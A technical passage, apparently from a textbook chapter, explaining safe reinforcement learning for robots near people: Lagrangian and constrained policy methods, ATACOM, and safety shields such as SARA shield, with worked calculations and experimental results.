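Designers can check for contradictions by looking for a single course of action that satisfies every rule at once. A rule to stay 1.05 metres from people conflicts with taking a screw from someone's palm, so the specification must explicitly permit contact and state when that permission applies. Other conflicts show up only when the designers do the arithmetic. A gripper that starts 1.5 metres from the hand and moves at no more than 0.25 m/s needs at least six seconds to arrive, so it cannot meet a five-second deadline. The designers will probably notice this if both rules are hard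 limits, because the problem then has no solution. But if both are penalties, training will run normally and the agent will break whichever rule reduces its reward less.

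## Training the agent under the constraints

Once the designers have written down the requirement, they have to choose where the agent will learn to meet it. It can practise in a simulator, learn from logs of past operation, or learn on the real machine.

### Simulator, logs or real machine

Training in simulation is fast and harms nobody, but the agent can perform much worse in the real world. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues trained a robot arm to play air hockey in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024). It scored with 87% of its shots in simulation and 12% on the real table. The arm still hit the puck hard, but small errors in its motion and in the model of the puck sent shots wide.

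Domain randomisation, which worked for Figure's walking robot, narrows this gap. For each episode, the designers draw the simulator's physical parameters $\xi$, such as friction, mass and delay, from a range $P$. The agent then solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[J_C(\pi,\xi)\right] \le d,$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ the expected cost and $d$ the budget. The policy can't rely on one exact value of friction, so it usually tolerates some error in the model.

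However, the budget now also limits an average over simulators. Suppose 5 of 100 simulated arms brake poorly, and the policy presses too hard in 20% of handovers with those arms and never with the others. The average violation rate is 1%, which meets a budget of 0.01. If the real arm also brakes poorly, it will press too hard in 20% of handovers. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that robustness to random variation gives no sound guarantee of safety. Designers can apply the budget to the worst simulated arm instead of the average across arms, though the robot will probably work more slowly.

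Learning from logs, known as offline reinforcement learning, doesn't expose anyone to a half-trained agent, and it costs little if the plant already records its operation. But the agent may learn to favour an action that the logs hardly contain, and it can't try that action during training to correct the mistake. Some theoretical guarantees assume that the logs cover every relevant situation, which Wei (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, calls impractical. One of Wei's algorithms needs only partial coverage and still guarantees a safe improvement on a reference policy. Its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ records, so halving the error takes four times as much data, which means three more winters of logs for a heating plant that has one.

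Training on the real machine avoids the gap but is slow and risky. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues estimated that learning air hockey from scratch would take three million steps and more than 100 hours. At 50 steps a second, the robot would be moving for only about 17 of those hours, and much of the rest would be spent resetting the table. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add that the random jitter that agents typically use to explore may cause problems for a robot's motors.

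A sensible compromise is to train the agent in simulation first and finish on the real machine. The second stage needs an algorithm that keeps the agent within the limits while it is still learning, and the most popular algorithms don't do this.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed penalty weight of the previous section with one that changes during training. It works with the function

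$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and looks for the policy that maximises it and the multiplier $\lambda$ that minimises it. If the cost is over budget, the bracket is positive and a larger $\lambda$ lowers $\mathcal{L}$. If the cost is under budget, a smaller $\lambda$ does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation.

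Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out each round of training roughly as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its cost $J_C$.
2. Update the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + K_I\,(J_C - d)\right)$.
3. Move the policy's parameters $\theta$ a small step in the direction $\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\left(\nabla_\theta J - \lambda \nabla_\theta J_C\right)$.

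The constant $K_I$ sets how fast the multiplier $\lambda$ reacts. The factor $\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$ stops a large $\lambda$ from causing huge steps. With $\lambda = 4$, for example, reward gets 20% of the weight and cost gets 80%.

Suppose each round consists of 1,000 handovers with a budget of 10 violations, and $K_I = 0.5$. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each policy update changes the number of violations by $2(4 - \lambda)$. The arm then gets faster and rougher when $\lambda$ is below 4, and gentler when it is above 4. The second and third columns show the results.

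| Round | Violations | $\lambda$ after update | Violations, damped version | $\lambda$ after update, damped version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 4 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 8 | 14 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 11.3 | 4.2 |

In round 4 the violations are back to 10, but the multiplier is still 8 because it reflects the accumulated excess from rounds 2 and 3. The policy therefore keeps getting gentler, the multiplier drops sharply, and the cycle begins again. The average over the first six rounds is exactly 10 violations per round, even though the arm broke the limit 18 times in each of two rounds.

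Stooke and colleagues recognised this as integral control, a method that reacts only to accumulated error and tends to overshoot. They saw oscillation or overshoot in most of their tasks in Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots move towards goals past hazards. A larger $K_I$ reduced the swings, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Their remedy adds two terms:

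$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I \sum \Delta + K_D \max(0,\, J_C - J_C^{\text{prev}})\right), \qquad \Delta = J_C - d.$$

The proportional term, with weight $K_P$, reacts to the current excess. The derivative term, with weight $K_D$, reacts when the cost is rising, even if it is still within budget. The last two columns of the table use $K_P = 0.25$ and $K_D = 0$. The violations still overshoot the budget once, then settle towards it.

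Researchers are still working on the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, though all its tests were in simulation. In the experiments in *CSPO* (2026), a high initial multiplier often made the standard method overcautious, while a low one could lead to long periods of constraint violation.

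Designers also cannot copy a good multiplier from another task. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a search for the largest fixed multiplier that preserved at least three-quarters of the reward gave 1 for a simple navigation task, 10 for a simulated car and 30 for a simulated four-legged robot. When the multiplier adjusted automatically, it peaked within three episodes on most tasks and then declined slowly.

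A single multiplier also applies the same penalty weight everywhere, so some methods learn a separate multiplier for each state, which allows a higher weight near a person. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learning separate multipliers makes the oscillation worse, partly because the network can wrongly penalise safe places close to a hazard. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes a different use, in which a multiplier balances reward against imitation of human corrections.

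### Limiting each update

Constrained policy optimization was an early attempt to keep the cost under control during training as well as at the end. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, replaced the slowly changing price with a small optimisation problem at every update:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le d, \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

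The advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is how much more reward action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the current policy's average there, and $A_C^{\pi_k}$ is the same for cost. The averages are over states that the current policy visits and actions that the new policy would choose. The first condition requires the new policy's predicted cost to fit the budget. The second keeps the new policy within a distance $\delta$ of the current one, because the prediction is reliable only for policies close to the current one. If the current policy is so far over budget that no new policy can satisfy both conditions, the algorithm ignores reward and only reduces cost.

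Achiam and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a single update can overshoot:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This guarantee is weaker than it looks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If $\epsilon_C$ is 0.1, the bound allows a cost of 140 over budget, but a robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted cost of only 100.

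In practice the method did much better than the bound. Simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle, or for collecting apples among bombs, and their cost stayed close to the limit. With a Lagrangian baseline, a four-legged robot's cost spiked after about 350 rounds, when the robot learned to run and the multiplier couldn't rise fast enough. Fixed penalties did worse on the same task. A penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

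Constrained policy optimization is now mainly of historical interest. Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian algorithms, which are easier to program, did as well or better. But the idea of controlling each update is still used. In *SB-TRPO*, Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025) guarantee that every update achieves a fixed fraction of the best available cost reduction, and use the rest of the step to improve reward. They say existing methods often either fail to get violations close to zero or become too cautious.

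Projecting a policy straight onto the safe set (the policies that meet the budget) requires a good estimate of where the set's boundary lies, which the agent doesn't have early in training. In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) instead move the policy towards the safe set in smaller steps. They first compute improved action probabilities that are guaranteed to be closer to the set, then train the neural network to copy them. They report steadier early training, and even their simplest version matched or beat highly tuned alternatives.

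A policy that gets closer to safe each round can still be unsafe during training, though. If each round removed a fifth of the excess, a policy that began 10 violations over budget would still be about one over after ten rounds. The network's copy may also be imperfect. SafeMPO is therefore a better way to train in a simulator, but it doesn't make a robot safe for people to stand beside while it is still learning.

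### Moving only in permitted directions

The methods so far let the agent try anything and then correct its policy. ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", instead changes what the agent's actions mean. The designers write each limit as a function $k(s)$ that must not exceed zero, and add a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$ that measures the remaining room:

$$k(s) + \mu = 0.$$

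All combinations of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The agent may choose only directions that run along it.

Suppose a gripper slides over a table with coordinates $x$ and $y$, and must not cross the line $x = 1$ metre because a person sits beyond it. Then $k = x - 1$ and $\mu = 1 - x$, so the slack $\mu$ is the distance to the line. Along the surface, each centimetre the gripper moves towards the person reduces the slack by a centimetre. The slack changes according to $\dot\mu = \alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu$, where $u_\mu$ is an artificial control input and $\alpha(0) = 0$. The closer the slack gets to zero, the more slowly it can change, and Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues prove that it never reaches zero in finite time.

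To stay on the surface, the speeds must satisfy $\dot x + \alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu = 0$. Sideways movement along $y$ doesn't appear in this condition, so it remains free. For movement along $x$, the projection that Liu, Zhang and colleagues used lets through a fraction

$$\frac{\alpha(\mu)^2}{1 + \alpha(\mu)^2}$$

of the speed the agent asks for. With $\alpha(\mu) = 10\mu$ and $\mu$ in metres, that is 96% at half a metre from the line, 50% at 10 centimetres and 1% at 1 centimetre. The agent can choose actions at random and still not cross the line.

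If the person leans in at 0.3 m/s, the line moves, and the same formulas also make the gripper back away at about 1 cm/s from half a metre, 15 cm/s from 10 centimetres and almost 30 cm/s from 1 centimetre. This works only if the robot has data on how fast the person is moving and can move at least as fast. In a simulation with ten obstacles that moved in fixed patterns at up to one and a half times the robot's speed, the robot reached its target without a collision in 87% of runs when it had their exact velocities. This fell to 58% when it estimated velocities from noisy positions, and to 24% when it treated the obstacles as stationary.

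#### Results on real robots

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues used ATACOM to continue training the air hockey robot on the real table. Performance fell at first because the agent's reward predictions from simulation were wrong and it had to relearn them. After 3,000 episodes and about 24 hours, the robot's success rate had risen from 12% to 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner. The largest violation of its limits stayed close to zero in the evaluations. This shows that a robot can learn a fast task on real hardware while keeping to its limits, but the limits here protected the robot's joints and the table, not people.

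Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent in simulation, where it had about nine collisions in two million steps, and then tested it on a real robot. The robot carried a cup past a person who was looking at a phone and reaching for an object. In 25 trials it never hit the person, and it completed the task 96% of the time. With so few trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. The robot's closest approach averaged 18.5 centimetres, which is less than the separation formula would allow even for a slow robot. A workplace version would therefore also need limits on contact force. The trials used a motion-capture system to track the person, and few factories have one.

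#### The 2026 extension

The original method slows movement both toward a limit and away from it. In the tabletop example, a gripper 1 centimetre from the line can retreat at only 1% of the speed the agent requests, so it stays near the line longer than necessary. Magliano and colleagues fixed this in July 2026 with ATACOM-DC. For each limit, the program calculates whether the requested action would bring the robot closer to it, and applies the usual slowing only if it would. The gripper can therefore retreat at full speed.

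In simulated air hockey and drone flight, agents learned faster with this change and often performed better in the end. Violations were similar or lower, except in the first stage of training, when the agents had more freedom to move. That exception matters because an agent's behaviour is least predictable early in training. Magliano and colleagues haven't yet tested the extension on a real robot, and its guarantee assumes a perfect model of the machine and its limits.

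Limits on contact force are harder to enforce with ATACOM, because it needs limits that change smoothly with the state, and force jumps when a gripper touches a hand. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) explains that the equations of motion switch abruptly between free movement, impact, sticking and sliding, so a single smooth safety function often stops being valid at the switch. For a handover robot, designers can apply ATACOM to the approach speed and leave the force to a separate controller or shield.

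### Safe at the end or safe throughout

The table compares results from separate studies. Because the tasks differ, it can't rank the methods.

| Method and test | Reward | Cost or violations after training | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, simulated four-legged robot (Achiam and colleagues) | High with a weight of 1, none with 5 | Massive with 1, minimal with 5 | Depend on the weight |
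| Lagrangian, Safety Gym (Stooke and colleagues) | High at moderate $K_I$, lower at high $K_I$ | Oscillates around the budget in many tasks | Repeated overshoots |
| Lagrangian with proportional term, Safety Gym (Stooke and colleagues) | High over a wide range of settings | Close to the budget | Far fewer |
| Constrained policy optimization, simulated running and gathering (Achiam and colleagues) | Similar to the Lagrangian baseline | Close to the budget | Small overshoots |
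| ATACOM, simulated air hockey with an accurate model (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues) | 87% of shots scored | Not reported separately | 0.1% of episodes |
| ATACOM-DC, simulated air hockey and drone (Magliano and colleagues) | Higher than ATACOM in most tasks | Close to zero | Close to zero, but sometimes higher than ATACOM at first |

An agent can also do well on a safety benchmark because the cost limit is lenient. In one of their Safety Gym tests, Stooke and colleagues used a limit of 200 per 1,000-step episode. If each step in contact with a hazard adds 1 to the cost, the robot can touch hazards for a fifth of the episode and still pass.

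Lagrangian methods and SafeMPO are meant to produce a policy that is safe when training ends. Other methods are meant to keep the agent safe throughout training, either on average or at every step. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) describes a method that reshapes each update so that it can reach only policies whose average cost fits the budget. ATACOM is designed to keep the agent within the limits at every step.

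An agent can also explore with a known safe policy as a backup. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a cautious policy that designers get from a small set of logs or an imperfect simulator. The agent explores to learn a model of its surroundings, and the cautious policy takes over when a pessimistic estimate suggests danger. When the agent then practises inside its model, an episode ends without further reward as soon as the cautious policy would step in, so the agent learns to avoid such situations. This approach requires a policy that is already safe. Designers may well have one for a heating plant with a conventional controller, but they may not for a new kind of robot.

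Designers can combine these methods, using different ones for different types of requirement. A Lagrangian method suits budgets for wear and comfort when the agent trains in a simulator, where exceeding a budget harms nobody. If the agent keeps learning near people, injury limits need a method that enforces them at every step.

### Warning signs

#### A good average that hides severe violations

Training charts usually show smoothed averages. In the Lagrangian example, a six-round average would show perfect compliance, but a designer who stopped after round 2 would have a policy that breaks the limit 18 times in 1,000 handovers. Designers should therefore stop the learning, save one policy and test it in new episodes, recording the worst force as well as the average cost. Even then, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing a severe violation that happens once in 10,000 handovers. Training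 data have the same weakness, because a safer policy produces fewer violations for the agent to learn from.

#### A policy that does nothing

Near-zero cost and low reward often mean that the agent has learned to avoid the task. A multiplier that stays at its maximum is another sign of this. ATACOM can cause a milder version of the problem. In a simple navigation test, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues set the slack rule so strictly that the robot never hit the obstacle but also failed to reach its target in time. Designers can detect both problems by comparing the agent's reward with that of a robot standing still, and by counting completed tasks separately from violations.

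#### Violations that appear only on the real machine

A method that relies on a model can violate its limits when the model overstates what the machine can do. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues tested this in simulation by giving ATACOM the wrong maximum speed for the arm. When the assumed speed was 10% to 50% too high, the program issued commands that the arm couldn't follow, and violations increased. When it was too low, violations generally decreased, but the arm hit the puck more slowly and scored less. Designers who are unsure of a motor's true limits should therefore enter a low estimate. They can also run the first real trials with nobody within reach and compare the measured speeds, distances and forces with the simulator's predictions for the same movements.

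## Checking each action before the robot carries it out

Training reduces violations but can't rule them out, so designers often put a separate program, called a shield, between the policy and the motors. The shield checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could break a hard limit. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) tested a shield in simulation on a robot arm that reached for targets while a person worked at the same table. Without a shield, the arm hit the person in about 20% of attempts, and neither a large penalty for collisions nor more frequent decisions improved training. With a shield, the arm never hit anyone while it was moving.

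A shield is easier to trust than a policy because it does much less. A policy is a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, and nobody can test it in every situation. The shield only checks whether the robot could still stop or slow down in time. This requires a model of the robot's motion and an assumed maximum speed for people, but no model of the task. Engineers can prove properties of the shield, and the proof stays valid when they retrain the policy.

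*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines the check as a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 if the program has verified action $a$ as safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one, so a crude model is good enough if all its errors are on the cautious side. When an action fails the check, the shield can replace it with a different, safe action or project it, which means choosing the safe action closest to it. Some designs instead use masking, which lets the agent choose only from safe actions.

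### Three ways to build the check

#### A table of safe moves

A discrete model divides the world into a finite number of states, and a shield built from it specifies in advance which actions are safe in each. Suppose a delivery robot moves along a corridor of square cells at 0, 1 or 2 cells per step, and its speed can change by at most 1 from one step to the next. A person may walk towards it at up to one cell per step. While moving, the robot must not touch the person.

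If the gap is five cells and the robot speeds up from 1 to 2, the gap shrinks to two cells. In the next step the robot can slow only to 1, so it may touch the person while still moving. The shield therefore forbids speeding up at a gap of five cells, although nothing goes wrong in that step, but allows it at six. A program finds such cases by working backwards from the forbidden states. It marks every state from which the robot might be unable to avoid a violation, and stops when it finds no more.

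Krasowski and colleagues describe an early shield of this kind, from 2018, that derives its model from temporal logic formulas. The agent submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The design suits systems with few states and few possible actions much better than it suits a robot arm. Splitting each of the nine numbers in the handover robot's state into ten ranges would give a billion states.

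#### A function that must stay positive

A control barrier function $h$ is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe states. The shield limits how fast $h$ may fall instead of storing a list of states.

Take a robot that approaches a person along a straight line. Let $d$ be the gap between them, $v$ the robot's speed towards the person, $w$ the person's speed towards the robot, and $u$ the robot's acceleration, which is the action. If the robot takes time $T_r$ to react and then brakes at rate $a$, it stops after $T_r + v/a$ seconds. What would be left of the gap by then, minus a margin $C$, is

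$$h = d - C - w\left(T_r + \frac{v}{a}\right) - vT_r - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

This is the separation formula from earlier, rearranged. The gap shrinks at rate $v + w$, and speeding up also lengthens the stop, so for a constant $w$

$$\dot h = -(v+w) - \left(T_r + \frac{v+w}{a}\right)u.$$

The barrier condition is $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. While $h$ is large, it may fall quickly. At $h = 0$ it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative. Solving for the action gives

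$$u \le \frac{\gamma h - (v+w)}{T_r + (v+w)/a}.$$

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general barrier function that also uses the person's measured acceleration. With the paper's settings of $C = 0.25$ metres, $T_r = 0.15$ seconds and $a = 2.5$ m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s towards a person who walks at 1.6 m/s needs a gap of 1.48 metres. The table shows the highest acceleration the simpler condition above allows at that speed, for the paper's value of $\gamma$ and a lower one.

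| Gap | $h$ | Limit with $\gamma = 9.65$ | Limit with $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.80 m | 1.32 m | 8.5 m/s² | 0.0 m/s² |
| 2.00 m | 0.52 m | 2.0 m/s² | −1.3 m/s² |
| 1.75 m | 0.27 m | 0.0 m/s² | −1.7 m/s² |
| 1.60 m | 0.12 m | −1.2 m/s² | −2.0 m/s² |
| 1.48 m | 0 m | −2.2 m/s² | −2.2 m/s² |

With the high value, the robot can hold its speed until the gap is 1.75 metres, but then has to brake hard. With the low value, it starts to slow at about 2.8 metres, so it brakes more gently but takes longer. At the edge it has to brake at 2.2 m/s², which is within its maximum of 2.5 m/s². The fraction in the condition keeps the required braking below the maximum at any speed, because $(v+w)/(T_r + (v+w)/a)$ is always less than $a$.

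A real arm needs one such condition for each pair of points on the robot and the person, and the shield then searches for the acceleration closest to the requested one that satisfies them all. The hard part is finding a suitable $h$, especially, as Krasowski and colleagues point out, when obstacles move. A condition for motion along a single line also doesn't cover swerving. If a person keeps approaching after the robot has stopped, the formula can require the robot to back away, possibly into something behind it.

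#### Every place a person could be

Reachability analysis doesn't predict what a person will do. It calculates everywhere the person could be. If a camera system locates a hand to within 2 centimetres, the measurement is 20 milliseconds old, and the hand moves at no more than 1.6 m/s, then $t$ seconds from now the hand is somewhere in a sphere of radius

$$r(t) = 0.02 + 1.6\,(t + 0.02) \text{ metres}.$$

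After 0.2 seconds the radius is 37 centimetres. The program does the same for the other body parts and for each link of the robot, then checks whether any of the person's shapes overlap the robot's. Exact reachable sets are generally impossible to compute, so programs use simpler shapes, often capsules (cylinders with rounded ends). These are slightly larger than the exact sets, which makes the robot more cautious but no less safe.

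Zhang and colleagues describe a method that computes reachable sets for a family of possible movements before the robot starts. While the robot runs, the method replaces the agent's chosen plan with the nearest safe one. Designers can add shields of this kind to a finished policy, whereas ATACOM has to be in place during training.

### SARA shield, cycle by cycle

SARA shield (Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis) is the safety program that Thumm and colleagues compared with simpler rules in the tests described earlier. On the real arm, it ran about 167 times a second, and each check took roughly 0.4 milliseconds. A learning agent usually chooses actions much less often. In the 2022 simulation, the agent chose an action five times a second, while the shield ran 250 times a second. If the shield checked only once per action, it would have to cover everything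 a person might do during the whole action, and it would reject far more actions.

Each cycle has six steps:

1. Compute the intended movement, which is the path from the robot's current state towards the agent's chosen target. The shield considers only its next few milliseconds.
2. Compute a failsafe trajectory that starts where that short movement ends and brakes the robot to a full stop along the same path. In the 2022 study, the joints could brake five times as hard here as in normal movement.
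3. Compute the reachable sets of every robot link and every body part from now until the stop. The robot's sets are narrow because its path is known. The person's sets grow in every direction.
4. Test for contact. If no link's set overlaps a body part's set in any time interval, the movement passes.
5. If contact is possible, classify it as clamping or free. Clamping is possible only if the person's set also touches a fixed object or a second robot link.
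6. Compare the robot's kinetic energy at that moment with the injury threshold for that body part and contact type. If every possible contact passes, the robot executes the intended movement. If even one fails, it follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed.

Step 5 can rule out clamping if the gap is wider than the body part, the robot's design prevents two links from closing on each other, or the link is moving away from the surface. The last test has to cover the whole link, because an elbow can swing towards a wall while the gripper moves away from it. The robot could also trap two hands together in a gap that neither would fill alone, so the shield treats body parts that might touch as one larger part and applies the lowest of their energy limits.

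Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s towards a hand, brakes at 5 m/s², and has an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the gripper. The hand's measured position has the same error and delay as in the earlier example. The table shows how close the hand can get before a check fails and the arm starts to brake.

| Rule | Gap at which braking starts |
|---|---|
| No contact while moving | 49 cm |
| Thin edge, clamping possible (0.02 J) | 46 cm |
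| Thin edge, free contact only (0.375 J) | 34 cm |
| Blunt gripper (0.49 J) | 31 cm |

At a gap of 45 centimetres, for example, the hand could meet the arm just before the arm stops, when the arm carries 0.03 joules. With a thin-edged tool, the arm may continue if the hand is in open space but has to brake if the hand is near the table. Braking lowers the arm's energy, so a later check may pass, in which case the arm continues at a lower speed instead of halting.

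### Why the guarantee lasts

Each check looks only a fraction of a second ahead, yet the guarantee covers the robot's whole working life. The argument is by induction.

The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose it begins a cycle either at rest or with a failsafe trajectory that passed the check. The shield then checks a new short movement followed by a new failsafe trajectory. If the check succeeds, the robot makes the movement and has a verified way to stop when it ends. If the check fails, the robot follows the old failsafe trajectory, which is still safe because the earlier check covered everything the person could do until the robot stopped. In both cases the next cycle begins under the same condition, and so does every later cycle.

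The argument doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds for both trained and untrained agents. But it requires that a robot at rest is safe, which isn't always true. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found an exception in the Safety Gym benchmark. In one task, a button can become forbidden at the moment the robot touches it, so standing still doesn't guarantee safety, and they left buttons out of their shield.

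In a factory, a stopped arm may be pinning someone's hand. SARA shield limits the first impact but not the squeeze that follows, so it is paired with a separate reaction that uses a force sensor at the gripper and responds within 100 milliseconds. A walking robot may fall over if it freezes in mid-stride.

### What the proof assumes

The proof also depends on conditions outside the program. Someone has to make sure that each of them holds at the actual workplace.

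| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The system measures every body part with a known maximum error and delay | The shield checks the wrong place. An extra delay of 50 milliseconds hides 8 centimetres of movement. |
| No body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | During a 0.2-second stop, a hand at 3 m/s covers 60 centimetres instead of 32 and can meet the arm before it has slowed down. |
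| The model contains every fixed object that could trap someone | The shield can mistake clamping for free contact. For a hand and a thin edge, it then allows about 19 times too much energy. |
| The person doesn't move into a harmful contact | The impact can exceed the limit even if the robot is at rest. |
| The robot follows its planned path within a known error | A heavy load or a worn brake makes the real stop longer than the one the shield checked. |
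| The system knows if someone is unusually large | A thick arm can get stuck in a gap that the shield considers too wide for clamping. |
| The robot starts from rest | The induction has no starting point. |

The speed limit is partly a matter of choice. Thumm and Althoff used 2 m/s in 2022 and the later study used 1.6 m/s, though both cited ISO 13855. Over a 0.2-second stop, this makes a difference in distance of 8 centimetres.

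Most of these failures give no warning. The system can notice when a camera loses sight of a hand and stop the robot, but if it mistakes a sleeve for a hand and reports a position 20 centimetres off, every check still passes. Bad measurements are therefore probably the most serious threat to a shield in daily use, and the proof doesn't protect against them.

Krasowski and colleagues explain that, when accounting for people's own movements, researchers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, under which unavoidable harm caused by someone else isn't treated as the robot's fault. That is a fair basis for a proof, but it does less to protect a worker who stumbles against a stationary blade, so the cover on the blade still matters.

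### What the experiments found

#### Learning to reach past a person

The simulated person's movements in the 2022 study came from a single motion-capture recording of someone walking up to a table and using a wrench. The team varied the starting time by up to a second and the position by up to 20 centimetres each way. The robot arm had six joints.

In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. It succeeded in about 65% of attempts with or without the shield. With the shield, about 10% of attempts ended when the recorded person walked into the stationary arm, and about 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the target.

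In the second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path. The unshielded agent hit the person in nearly every attempt during the first half of training and in about 25% at the end. Because a collision ended the attempt, it rarely explored the area beyond the person, and it never learned to reach the target. The shielded agent learned to go round the person. The shield therefore improved both learning and safety, though only in simulation and with a person who never reacted to the arm.

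#### Contact tests on a real arm

The SARA shield team tested forces and energies on a real arm. For clamping, the arm pressed on a certified measuring device five times for each combination of four tool shapes and settings for five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. For free contact, the arm hit a pendulum of varying mass, and the team used the height of the swing to work out the energy the pendulum had received. The energy always stayed below the threshold in the program.

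These tests confirm the energy calculation well, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of the system. For the clamping tests, the team entered the position of the body part by hand, so the results did not depend on tracking a person. The arm also followed a scripted path rather than a learned policy. The proof applies equally to both, but an agent that keeps changing direction could trigger the shield more often.

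In another trial, people worked within reach of the moving arm. The arm completed 93.7% of the movement it would have made without a shield, compared with 55.9% when the program allowed no contact. The 93.7% is close to the 92.6% found in simulation, which suggests that the simulated comparison was realistic.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory system whose developers used the SARA method to analyse the robot's movements near people. The contact energies were consistent with the limits for hands, arms and torso. The developers considered head contact unlikely because the robot worked between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor. However, someone bending down to pick up a part could put their face, which has the lowest limit, at that height.

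#### Eight tasks in Human-Robot Gym

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) combines SARA shield with eight simulated tasks so that researchers can compare agents under the same safety guarantee. The tasks range from reaching a point to hammering and stacking with a person, whose movements come from recordings. The shield stops the robot before any contact in six of the tasks, and slows it to 5 millimetres per second before contact in the two handover tasks. At 5 millimetres per second, the robot would take ten seconds to cover the last 5 centimetres. The energy limits would allow a blunt gripper to move about a hundred times faster against a clamped hand.

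The team trained agents on six tasks. The agents learned to reach, and to pick up and place objects, where the best agent succeeded nearly every time and beat the hand-written program it had partly imitated. They succeeded only some of the time at lifting a board with a person and handing an object over. None learned to take an object from a person or to stack blocks with a person. The team attributed the difficulty to complicated manipulation and human movement. The paper doesn't report how often the shield intervened, so readers can't tell how much the very slow contact speed contributed to the difficulty.

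Agents may also simply memorise the recordings a benchmark is built on. For the lifting task, the team trained agents on seven recordings and tested them on two others, where they performed only slightly worse. Two recordings are a small test, though, and a recorded person can pause to wait for the robot but can't decide to do something different.

### Slow robots and frozen robots

The main objection to shields is that a robot that plans for the worst case will hardly move. In a crowd it may find no safe path and stop, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The cafeteria study described earlier found that robots need to account for people making room for them, which a worst-case shield does not allow for.

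A rough calculation shows how quickly free space shrinks as a room gets more crowded. Suppose each person occupies a circle of radius 30 centimetres and could reach anything within 94 centimetres in the 0.4 seconds before the robot stops. If people stand at random at a density of 0.8 per square metre, as in the busiest part of the cafeteria study, only about 11% of the floor is out of everyone's reach. At 0.1 per square metre, 76% is. The robot can use even less of the floor than this, because it has width and needs a connected path.

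Freezing is not dangerous in itself, but it gives people a reason to switch off the shield, and a robot that freezes in a doorway blocks the exit.

#### Allowing harmless contact

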